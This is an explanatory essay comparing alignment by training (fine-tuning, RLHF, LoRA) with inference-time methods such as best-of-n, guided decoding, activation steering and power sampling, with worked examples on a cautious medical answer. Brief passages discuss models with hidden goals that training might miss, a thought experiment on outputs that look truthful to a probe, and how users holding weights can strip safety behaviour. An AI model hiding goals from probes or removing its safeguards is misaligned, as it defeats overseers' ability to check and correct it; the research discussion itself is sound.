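# Is behaviour steered by inference-time optimization as stable as behaviour learned through training?

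## Two ways to change what a model does, and three meanings of stable

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the string and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The network's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training, hold what it has learned. Developers normally don't change them once the model is in use.

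Pretraining on web text does not by itself produce an assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, straight after pretraining, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

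Developers close that gap, and shape finer traits such as tone or caution, either by changing the model's weights or by leaving them alone and intervening while the model generates. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) calls these training-time and inference-time alignment. Under conditions that can be stated exactly, both can aim at the same distribution of answers. But whether the resulting behaviour is equally stable depends a good deal on the method and the kind of stability.

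A single request can serve to compare the methods. A user writes that their chest has felt tight since yesterday and asks whether to double their blood-pressure tablets. The developer wants a cautious answer: leave the dose alone and get medical help now. The base model, meaning the model before any of the changes below, gives an answer like that some of the time and a breezy dosing recommendation the rest of the time. (Many researchers keep the term "base model" for a network fresh from pretraining, but the starting point can just as well be a finished chat model.)

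### The reward model

Several of the methods need a number that says how good an answer is. A reward model supplies it. Human judges read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, fit it with an output that produces a single score, and train it so that the scores predict the judges' choices. In the standard version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B is

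1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

A wins half the time if the scores are equal and about 88% of the time if it leads by 2 points. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

In the medical case, clinicians would compare many pairs of answers, and the reward model would learn to score the cautious ones higher. Its scores only approximate the clinicians' judgment, and if few of the pairs covered children's doses, for example, they may be poor on that topic. The same reward model can guide training or a search at generation time, so its errors affect both.

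### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a behaviour into a model. People write example answers, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. For the medical assistant, clinicians would write example replies to questions about drugs and symptoms.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further by letting the model learn from its own attempts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the usual procedure with OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which were used for supervised fine-tuning, and ranked model outputs for a set of 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. The model then answered a third set of 31,000 prompts, the reward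 model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Pushing that last step too hard produces text that scores highly but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they measure the movement as a KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the new model than under the starting model. If the two models behave identically, the result is zero. If every answer the new model gives is twice as probable as before, the result is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty is largest where the new model favours answers to which the starting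 model gave almost no probability. A coefficient, usually written β, sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given amount of movement.

Once training ends, the developer can delete the reward model. The caution is now in the weights, so the model responds cautiously in one ordinary pass of generation. Such a model is a trained policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that turns situations into actions.

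Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use a shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W and learn a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The adapted layer computes with W + BA. On GPT-3, this cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA determines how a change is stored but not the training objective, so it works with either supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. The developer can add BA into W, after which the model runs like any other, and can subtract it again later. The medical caution could thus be stored in the model's main weights or in a small separate file, which anyone who receives it can choose not to load.

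### Intervening during generation

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest inference-time method. The system draws n answers from the base model, scores each with the reward model and shows the user the one with the highest score. For the question about tablets, the base model might generate sixteen answers, some reckless and some careful, and the user would see only the top-scoring one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

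Choosing the best of n drafts moves the distribution of answers less than one might expect. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a known upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for sixteen drafts and under 6 for a thousand. The method also depends on what the base model can write, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls a fundamental limitation of sampling methods. If one draft in twenty is suitably cautious, sixteen drafts contain at least one such answer only about 56% of the time.

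Guided decoding intervenes before a full answer exists. Mudgal and colleagues train a second network, called a prefix scorer, to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will earn if the base model completes it. At each step, the system multiplies the estimate for each candidate token by a strength setting, takes the exponential, and multiplies the base model's probability for that token by the result. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the answer so far reads "You should", and the base model gives "double" a probability of 0.6 and "call" 0.2. If the scorer rates "call" 2 points higher and the strength is 1, "call" becomes roughly two and a half times as likely as "double". In a blockwise variant, the system samples several short continuations, keeps the best and repeats. This variant matched the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. The base model's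 weights never change, but the scorer has to be trained, so an "inference-time" method can still involve training.

Activation steering changes a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from its input to its next-token probabilities. Unlike weights, activations are new for every input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer runs the model on contrasting examples, here cautious and reckless medical answers, and subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other to get a steering vector. During generation, software adds this vector to the activations at one or more layers, without comparing or scoring drafts.

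Prompting is the simplest method. The developer puts an instruction before the user's message, perhaps with a few examples of good answers. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, cite URIAL, a method that used one system prompt and three examples and performed comparably to fine-tuning. The instruction takes up some of the model's limited context, and the results can vary with its phrasing and the order of the examples.

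| Method | What carries the caution | What happens when the question arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF | The model's own weights | One ordinary pass |
| LoRA | A small add-on file, or the weights after merging | One ordinary pass |
| Best-of-n | A reward model and selection code | n drafts, n scores, one answer shown |
| Guided decoding | A prefix scorer and decoding code | Reweighting at each token, or a choice among short blocks |
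| Activation steering | A vector and the code that adds it | One pass with shifted activations |
| Prompting | Text in the context | One pass over a longer input |

### Search and fixed intervention

Researchers classify inference-time methods in several ways. *GrAInS* (2025) separates methods that act on the output from those that act on hidden activations. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) classifies them by the structure of the process, placing best-of-n among the linear methods and separate from tree search. Pan and colleagues classify them by whether they act before, during or after decoding.

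For stability, it probably matters more whether the system evaluates an answer against an objective while producing it. Best-of-n and guided decoding do this, which makes them inference-time optimization in the strict sense. They treat each request as a new problem, whereas a trained policy relies on a solution learned in advance. A steering vector or a system prompt involves no such evaluation. The developer chooses it beforehand, and it stays the same whatever the user asks.

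Some methods are mixed cases. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering methods that use gradient-based optimization to find the intervention, but the optimization finishes before anyone uses the model, so the result is more like LoRA than best-of-n. Some adaptive methods add the steering vector only when a probe inside the network detects a likely error, but they still do not compare possible answers.

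The two groups can fail for different reasons. Best-of-n can pick an answer that the reward model overrates, and drawing more samples gives it more chances to do so. A steering vector built from contrasting examples avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward model. Its typical problem is that the direction for "cautious" may overlap with directions for other things, so steering also disrupts behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

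A small experiment by Pan and colleagues shows how easily evidence about different methods can be conflated. They compared safety methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using a set of adversarial attacks and a set of harmless questions. SCANS, an activation steering method, blocked 97.8% of the attacks and refused 0.8% of the harmless questions. SafeDecoding, which represented fine-tuning, blocked 94.6% and refused 54.4%. This is a good result for steering, but on one small, old model. The experiment did not test best-of-n, since the other two training-free methods were the URIAL prompt and a method that checks requests after randomly dropping parts of them. The good result also doesn't hold for fixed interventions in general, since URIAL blocked only 66.6% of the same attacks.

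### Three tests of stability

"Stable" can mean at least three things for the medical assistant.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** The behaviour should hold on requests unlike those the developer used to build or tune the method. The user might ask in Welsh, ask about a drug for a dog, or wrap the question in a short story. Researchers tend to expect training to do better on this test. Pan and colleagues argue that training-free methods cannot draw on large sets of alignment data and so may fail on unseen or harder cases. Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when a behaviour has to be global and persistent. Both arguments rest more on how the methods work than on direct comparisons, and the SCANS result is already in some tension with them.

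**Users who hold the weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and modify it. Behaviour is stable against these users to the extent that removing it takes effort. Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility among the merits of an adaptation method, and observe that fine-tuning is hard to reverse while methods that leave the model unchanged are easy to reverse. Easy reversal helps a developer who wants to undo a change, but it is a weakness when the developer wants the behaviour to persist and users can remove it.

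**Consistency across turns and situations.** The assistant should be as careful in the fortieth message as in the first, and when filling in a repeat prescription form as when chatting. Ostermann and colleagues' criterion of reliability covers steady behaviour over repeated trials and small variations of input within one domain. Consistency here also requires the answers to fit together. An assistant's replies could each be defensible on their own but inconsistent together, for example if it warned the user at noon against doubling the dose, then helped schedule the doubled dose at six.

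A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a hospital downloads a chat model whose training made it cautious even on drug questions far from anything in its training data. The model passes the test on unfamiliar inputs. The hospital then fine-tunes it on its own specialist records and unintentionally weakens that caution, so the trained behaviour fails the second test. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) addresses this situation, in which fine-tuning for a specialty has degraded the internal structure that the model's safe behaviour depends on. The paper proposes activation steering guided by a second, well-aligned model, but whoever runs the hospital's copy can switch that off too.

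## Why reward training and reward-guided sampling aim at the same distribution

RLHF and best-of-n are more closely related than they look. The KL penalty in RLHF fixes an exact distribution of answers for training to reach on each prompt, and a sampler using the same reward model can aim at that distribution without changing the language model's weights.

### The distribution that maximizes the training objective

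Fix one prompt and consider all the answers a model could give to it. Let base(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, r(y) the reward model's score for y, and π(y) the probability of y under the policy that training is looking for. Reward training with a KL penalty seeks the π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ base),

where E is the average over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is also an average over those answers, of log(π(y)/base(y)), so the two terms combine into

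E[ r(y) − β log(π(y)/base(y)) ].

Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) changes nothing, but it lets the logarithms merge:

−β · E[ log( π(y) / (base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

The quantity base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

target(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With this definition, the whole objective becomes

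β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ target).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the target is the only policy that maximizes the objective. This target is the reward-tilted distribution, which reweights the base model's probability of each answer by that answer's exponentiated reward. Zhang (2026) proves the result as a lemma in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* and calls the solution classical. The last formula also shows that any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the target.

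Suppose the base model has only three possible answers for the user with the tight chest who asks about doubling their tablets: double the dose (probability 0.6), keep to the dose (0.3), or keep to the dose and get medical help now (0.1). The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weighted values are 0.6 · 1, 0.3 · 2.718 and 0.1 · 7.389, which sum to Z ≈ 2.154. Dividing each value by Z gives the target column below. The last column, for best-of-4, uses a different formula, explained later.

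| Answer | Base model | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the dose | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Keep to the dose | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Keep to the dose, get help now | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The target has an average reward of 1.06 and a KL divergence of 0.30 nats from the base model, so its objective is about 0.77, which is log Z. The base model's objective is 0.5. A policy that always gave the best answer would have a reward of 2, but its divergence from the base model would be log 10 ≈ 2.30, so its objective would be −0.30.

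So even perfect training at β = 1 would leave this model telling 28% of such users to double their dose. At β = 0.5, that share falls to about 7%, and the share who get the best answer rises to 66%. More training at the same settings won't eliminate the reckless answer, so a developer who wants it gone needs a smaller β, a reward that penalises it more, or a separate filter.

### The same formula from Bayes' rule

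*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the target through Bayesian inference rather than optimization. The derivation uses a yes-or-no variable that means "this answer is good", where answer y is good with probability exp(r(y)/β). This is a valid probability only if no reward exceeds zero, so in the example we can subtract 2 from every score, which doesn't affect the target. The three answers are then good with probability 0.14, 0.37 and 1.

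Now suppose we learn only that the model's answer was good, and we want the probability that it was y. By Bayes' rule, this is the prior probability of y times the probability that y is good, divided by the sum of that product over all answers. With the base model as the prior, this is again base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so the probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 as before.

This reading also gives a way to sample from the target distribution without training the model. The sampler draws an answer y from the base model, keeps it with probability exp(r(y)/β), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The answers it keeps follow the target exactly. In the example it keeps about 29% of answers, but a stricter reward or a smaller β can push that share towards zero, so practical systems use the approximate methods described below.

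The idea is older than language models. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes control as inference, a general framework in which an agent chooses actions by assuming it will do well and inferring which actions are probable given that assumption. Levine adds an "optimality" variable to every time step, which is true with probability exp(reward), and conditions on it being true at every step. He credits earlier versions to Todorov, Toussaint, Ziebart and Kappen.

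*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that Levine's version of the framework has a clear shortcoming as an account of reinforcement learning in general, where the agent must learn to control a system it does not know. This objection is weaker for plain text generation, because the "system" just appends the chosen token to the string.

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. RLHF approximates the target by variational inference, searching among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the target. Decoding-time methods approximate it by sampling. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) likewise treats aligning a model to a reward as a goal shared by post-training and test-time methods, with the same tilted distribution as the target. Errors in the reward model therefore affect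 the target for both approaches, though they need not cause the same degree of over-optimization in each, while approximation errors depend on the method used.

### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n is the most familiar sampler, and it does not quite aim at the target. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution for the case where no two answers have the same reward. The probability that y wins is

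(probability that one draft scores at or below y)ⁿ − (probability that one draft scores below y)ⁿ.

With four drafts, "double the dose" is chosen only if all four drafts contain that answer, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. "Keep to the dose" is chosen with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.53, and the best answer with probability about 0.34.

This distribution lies about 0.52 nats from the base model. The upper bound given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 0.64 for four drafts. Researchers commonly treated that formula as the exact divergence until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only a bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable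 that the same draft is unlikely to appear twice, which is more typical of long free text than of yes-or-no questions.

For these rewards, no value of β makes the target match the best-of-4 column. The tilted distribution at the same distance of 0.52 nats has β ≈ 0.76 and probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45. Its average reward is 1.26, compared with 1.21 for best-of-4. The distributions differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. Raising the top answer's score from 2 to 20 would leave the best-of-4 column unchanged but move nearly all of the target's probability onto that answer.

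*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that reward training and reward-guided sampling coincide exactly when the rewards of the base model's answers follow a suitably shifted exponential distribution. Reward models rarely produce such a distribution, but the result shows that the gap between the two methods depends on how the rewards are distributed.

Soft best-of-n removes the mismatch by drawing N answers and picking one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that its output distribution converges to the RLHF optimum as N grows, if the rewards are bounded and both methods use the same reward and the same β. In a large enough batch, each answer appears in proportion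 to its base probability, so weighting the choice by exp(r/β) makes the chance of returning an answer proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), as in the RLHF optimum.

Convergence can be slow, though. In the three-answer example, soft best-of-4 gives the answers probabilities of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, roughly halfway from the base model to the target. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) uses soft best-of-n to approximate a target that it can sample directly only one token at a time.

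### Soft value and the exact next-token rule

Because the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, a system that samples from the target token by token needs to know how promising each unfinished answer is. The right measure is the soft value:

V(prefix) = β log E[ exp(r/β) | prefix ],

where the average runs over all the ways the base model might finish the answer from that prefix. For a finished answer V equals the reward, and before the first token it equals β log Z.

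Under the target, the probability of starting an answer with a given prefix is the sum of the target probabilities of all its endings, which works out to base(prefix) · exp(V(prefix)/β) / Z. Dividing the value of this expression for one prefix by its value for the prefix one token shorter gives the exact rule for the next token:

target(token | prefix) = base(token | prefix) · exp( (V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)) / β ).

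Suppose both careful answers begin with "Keep" and the reckless one begins with "Double". After "Keep", the base model gives the plain version three times in four and adds the advice to get help one time in four. The average of the exponentiated rewards is 0.75 · 2.718 + 0.25 · 7.389 ≈ 3.886, so V ≈ 1.36. The rule raises the probability of "Keep" from 0.4 to 0.4 · exp(1.36 − 0.77) ≈ 0.72, which matches the combined probability of the two careful answers in the target column.

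The ordinary average reward after "Keep" is 1.25, slightly below the soft value. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the soft value always lies between the average and the maximum, approaching the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. The gap between the average and the soft value is large when good endings are rare. If one ending in a hundred has a reward of 10 and the rest have none, the average is 0.1, but the soft value at β = 1 is about 5.4. The soft value is higher because a policy can choose the good ending, which gives it a reward of 10 minus a penalty of log 100 ≈ 4.6 for always producing an ending that the base model produces one time in a hundred.

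The same arithmetic shows that the equivalence can break when a tool decides the ending. Suppose a search engine returns a useful page one time in a hundred. The policy cannot choose the good outcome, so calling the tool is worth 0.1. A calculation that tilts whole episodes by their reward still values the call at 5.4, because it treats the search results as if the policy could improve them. Levine describes this as optimism that leads to risk-seeking behaviour, and recommends a variational version that keeps the environment's probabilities fixed. Zhang similarly notes that, for language agents, the match between whole-answer and token-by-token targets holds for deterministic generation but can fail when tools return random outputs. This doesn't matter for an assistant that only writes text, but it might for one that also looks things up.

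### Estimating soft value in practice

If the exact soft value of every prefix were known, sampling from the target would take time linear in the length of the answer, according to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026). But computing these values requires averaging over every possible ending, so *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats them as intractable and uses learned approximations.

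The prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues is one such learned estimate, although it estimates the average reward of a prefix's completions rather than the soft value. They train it either by regressing on the rewards of sampled completions or by requiring a prefix's score to equal the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Sampling guided by this scorer solves a token-by-token version of the objective, which they describe as more restrictive than the sequence-level version behind RLHF.

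In the three-answer example, exact average rewards give 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, so the difference between average rewards and soft values hardly matters. It would matter a lot if valuable endings were rare, because a scorer that outputs 0.1 where the soft value is 5.4 will steer the system away from the prefix it should most favour. Scorers also make prediction errors, which can add up over a long conversation.

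*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024) estimates the correct quantity and limits the effect of estimation errors. Its "twist functions" approximate the average exponentiated reward of a prefix, exp(V/β). The method writes many partial answers in parallel. At intervals, it duplicates those whose twist has risen and drops those whose twist has fallen. At the end, it weights the finished answers with the true reward instead of the estimate. Inaccurate twists therefore waste computation and make the results noisier, but they do not change the distribution that the method approaches as the number of parallel answers grows.

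### How QAlign reaches the target without value estimates

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoid value estimates altogether. Their method, QAlign, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that wander from one candidate to another by a rule chosen so that, in the long run, the time spent on each candidate matches its probability under the target. It works as follows:

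1. Draw a complete answer from the base model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that position, and have the base model write a new ending.
3. Score the new answer. Accept it with probability exp((new reward − old reward)/β) times the old length divided by the new length, or with certainty if that product exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as the budget allows.

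The three-answer case shows why the chain settles on the target distribution, if we assume that the answers have equal length and each step rewrites the whole answer. Under the target, the chain is at "double the dose" 27.9% of the time. From there it proposes the best answer with probability 0.1 and always accepts it, so the flow to the best answer is 0.279 · 0.1 ≈ 0.028. The chain is at the best answer 34.3% of the time, proposes "double the dose" with probability 0.6, and accepts with probability exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so the flow back is also about 0.028. Every pair of answers balances like this, so once the chain reaches the target distribution, it stays there.

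Neither Z nor the base model's probabilities appear in the acceptance rule, because they cancel. QAlign therefore needs only a reward model and the ability to sample continuations, so it could run on a closed model through an API that accepts partial answers. However, successive answers share their openings, which slows the exploration of very different ones. The candidate answers follow the target distribution, but QAlign shows the user a kind of consensus among them rather than the last answer in the chain. It takes a majority vote when the task has a definite answer, and otherwise returns the answer most similar to the rest.

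Faria and Smith contrast QAlign with best-of-n, which has no fixed target. Under strong assumptions, including that the main cluster of rewards follows a bell curve, they find that best-of-n behaves roughly like a tilted distribution whose β keeps shrinking as n grows. A larger budget therefore brings QAlign closer to the distribution the developer chose, but moves best-of-n towards ever higher scores.

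### Reading the formula backwards

The formula also runs in the other direction. If training lands exactly on the target, then solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( trained(y) / base(y) ) + β log Z.

In the example, the logarithms of the ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and adding log Z ≈ 0.77 recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Because log Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, it doesn't affect which answers have higher rewards.

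This applies even if the developer never used a reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the optimal policy for the reward implied by its own changes. That includes models from supervised fine-tuning and badly trained models. Being optimal for some reward therefore doesn't make a model good, since the implied reward may have little to do with what the developer wanted.

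The implied reward can then guide a different model. At each token, Mitchell and colleagues take the log-probabilities of the Llama 2 70B base model and add the difference between those of the 7B chat model and the 7B base model. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours a place, as it should, but the wrong city. The large base model gives high probability to the right city but also to a year. The combination produces the right city. Over several model families, it recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that separates a small fine-tuned model from a large one, as judged by GPT-4. The method only approximates the tilted distribution because it rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas an exact version would rescale them once for the whole answer.

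*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a fine-tuned model. It runs one small model with two system prompts, for instance "You are an AI assistant" and the same sentence with "emotional" added, and uses the difference in log-probabilities as a reward for emotional writing. A weighted sum of such differences, fitted to 50–100 examples of one user's preferences, then steers a larger frozen model.

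The correspondence is even closer at the level of individual tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that each reward function for text generation has exactly one optimal set of token-level values. Zhang shows that in a perfectly fitted policy, β times the log-ratio for each token equals the change in soft value that token causes. The trained weights would then hold the same information as an ideal prefix scorer, so in principle steering can express anything that training can. Any difference in stability must come from how each method computes and stores that information, and from how far real systems fall short of the ideal.

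### When the two routes actually coincide

The two routes aim at the same distribution only if they start from the same base model and use the same reward and β. This is easy to arrange in an experiment, but in a product the team that tunes the decoder may use a newer reward model than the team that trained the policy. The result does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, prompting or activation steering unless someone works out their implied rewards, because none of these methods starts from a reward and a β.

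The two methods aim at the same distribution only if training includes the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model is perfect. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes KL-regularized reinforcement learning as heavily used in large-scale post-training.

The target distribution also depends on which model the penalty refers to. Zhang's method measures divergence from the recent checkpoint that generated the training data, which changes as training goes on. Suppose whole-answer training were run for two exact rounds at β = 1, with the first penalized for diverging from the base model and the second for diverging from the result of the first. The final distribution would be proportional to base(y) · exp(2r(y)), the same as after a single round at β = 0.5. A sampler applied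 to the base model at β = 1 would therefore target a different distribution from the trained model's.

Training must also run to convergence, and the network must be able to represent the target, but neither is guaranteed. The target is a formula over all possible answers, and Korbak and colleagues note that it may lie outside the distributions that any setting of the weights can produce. A small LoRA correction narrows the range further. The training method begins to matter when the target is out of reach, because, as Zhang points out, two losses with the same ideal solution can lead to different policies within a restricted class of models. Samplers similarly need enough computing time. Soft best-of-n needs many drafts and QAlign many steps, and a system that must answer within a second or two may not have time for either.

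The derivation began by fixing one prompt, which is its most important limitation for questions of stability. Beirami and colleagues analyse the objective prompt by prompt, but acknowledge in a footnote that in practice one can only solve it on average over a set of prompts. Faria and Smith add that even within that set, a single network has to trade accuracy on some prompts for accuracy on others.

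For a prompt outside the training set, such as a question in Welsh about a drug for a dog, the formula still defines a target, because the base model and the reward model both assign numbers to every possible answer. A sampler with enough time will approach that target, whether or not the reward model's scores on the subject are sensible. The trained network was never corrected on this prompt, so its behaviour depends on how training on other prompts carried over, which the formula does not constrain. Its answer could be worse than the target or, if the reward model's scores are unreliable for questions about dogs, better.

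## The view that it makes no difference where the optimization happens

The derivation shows that a trained policy and a sampler can have the same target distribution, but it doesn't show that the working systems are equally stable. On the view that it makes no difference where the optimization happens, the developer gets the same behaviour with the same stability whether the compute is used once, in training, or some of it is used again for every answer. There are other arguments for this view, and some of them are good.

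### Training as conditioning

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest treating a newly pretrained model as a predictor of the world that has learned about it only from the text in its training data. A prompt then works like an observation, from which the model infers what kind of situation would contain those words and predicts what would come next. On their account, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can also work like observations.

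According to the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor, now with a built-in condition such as "a clinician would approve of the following reply", and has not become something else, such as an agent with goals of its own. If that is right, training a model to be cautious and conditioning it to be cautious at run time would give the same predictor under the same condition, and there would be little reason to expect one to be more stable than the other.

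The main support for the hypothesis is the Bayesian derivation by Korbak and colleagues, which also shows that the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty, β. Dividing β by 50 has the same effect as conditioning on fifty independent verdicts that the answer is good. This is still formally conditioning, but the evidence is so strong that the base model's prior has very little influence.

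Hubinger and colleagues are themselves unsure whether prediction is the best framework for RLHF. One reason for doubt is mode collapse, the tendency of reinforcement learning to settle on one high-scoring answer and neglect others just as good. In the target distribution, two answers that earn the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities that the base model gave them. So a model that collapses onto one of them has not simply conditioned its predictions on the reward.

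A dispute about safety depends on whether this view is right. Hubinger and colleagues regard careful conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of a language model, and some people in the field argue further that RLHF is more dangerous. Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that this argument is "probably false" for models of equal usefulness, though he calls the question complicated and says he is uncertain. He suspects that the differences are small and that it will take experiments to settle the question.

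Commenters under the post who favoured conditioning said that pretraining checks a predictor's probabilities against real text, so a hidden goal would have to show up as bad predictions, which training would correct. Fine-tuning removes that check because the model's outputs are no longer predictions of anything. They also worried about side effects, since a model that has learned to predict polite conversations may change in other, unintended ways. The replies pointed out that useful conditions have the same problem. A prompt that asks for the action most likely to achieve some result elicits text like that of someone pursuing that result. A filter that keeps the best of many drafts tends to keep those that read as if a capable, purposeful person wrote them, much as reinforcement learning would.

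The most interesting argument for a real difference was that two models can behave identically but differ internally. Suppose a developer trains one model with a reward from a probe, a small classifier that scores the model's activations for "truthfulness", and trains a second model only to copy the first one's outputs. The two now behave identically, but the probe would probably score the first as more truthful, because that model was trained directly to raise the score. This is only a thought experiment, but the equivalence doesn't rule it out, because it covers only outputs. Two models with the same outputs could also respond differently when somebody modifies them.

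### Power sampling

The conditioning hypothesis reinterprets training, whereas Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do without it. They take a base model, raise the probability of every complete answer to a power α, rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and sample from the result. At α = 4, the value they settled on, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. They use no reward model, training data or answer key.

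This is a reward-tilted distribution in disguise. Let the reward of an answer be the logarithm of its own probability under the base model, r(y) = log base(y). Then

base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = base(y) · base(y)^(1/β) = base(y)^(1 + 1/β),

so α = 1 + 1/β, or β = 1/(α − 1). Power sampling at α = 4 therefore has the same target as reward training with log-probability as the reward and β = 1/3.

Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power is different from lowering the temperature, a common setting that sharpens each next-token choice separately. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give a toy case in which a model adding 2 and 2 starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. Guesses are right 55% of the time and plans 95%. Sharpening each token by a power of 4 raises the share of guesses to about 84%. Sharpening whole answers by the same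 power raises the share of plans to 55%, because the most probable whole answer begins with a plan. Ji and colleagues derive a correction factor for sampling this way one token at a time, equal to the exponentiated soft value with log-probability as the reward.

Karan and Du's sampler rewrites its answers much as QAlign does, but uses the base model's probabilities instead of a reward model. It extends the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten rewrites after each block. On their mathematics problems, this generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved in one attempt on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of the kind used in the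 GRPO training.

| Starting model | No change | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on the Qwen models. It beats GRPO on Phi, but GRPO barely improved that model. Low temperature alone produces much of the gain, and power sampling adds another 3 to 8 points. Ji and colleagues replaced power sampling's rewriting with lookahead from a few candidate tokens. In the slowest case, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, with slightly better accuracy. Their sampler scored about 3 points below GRPO on MATH500 for each of the three base models they tested.

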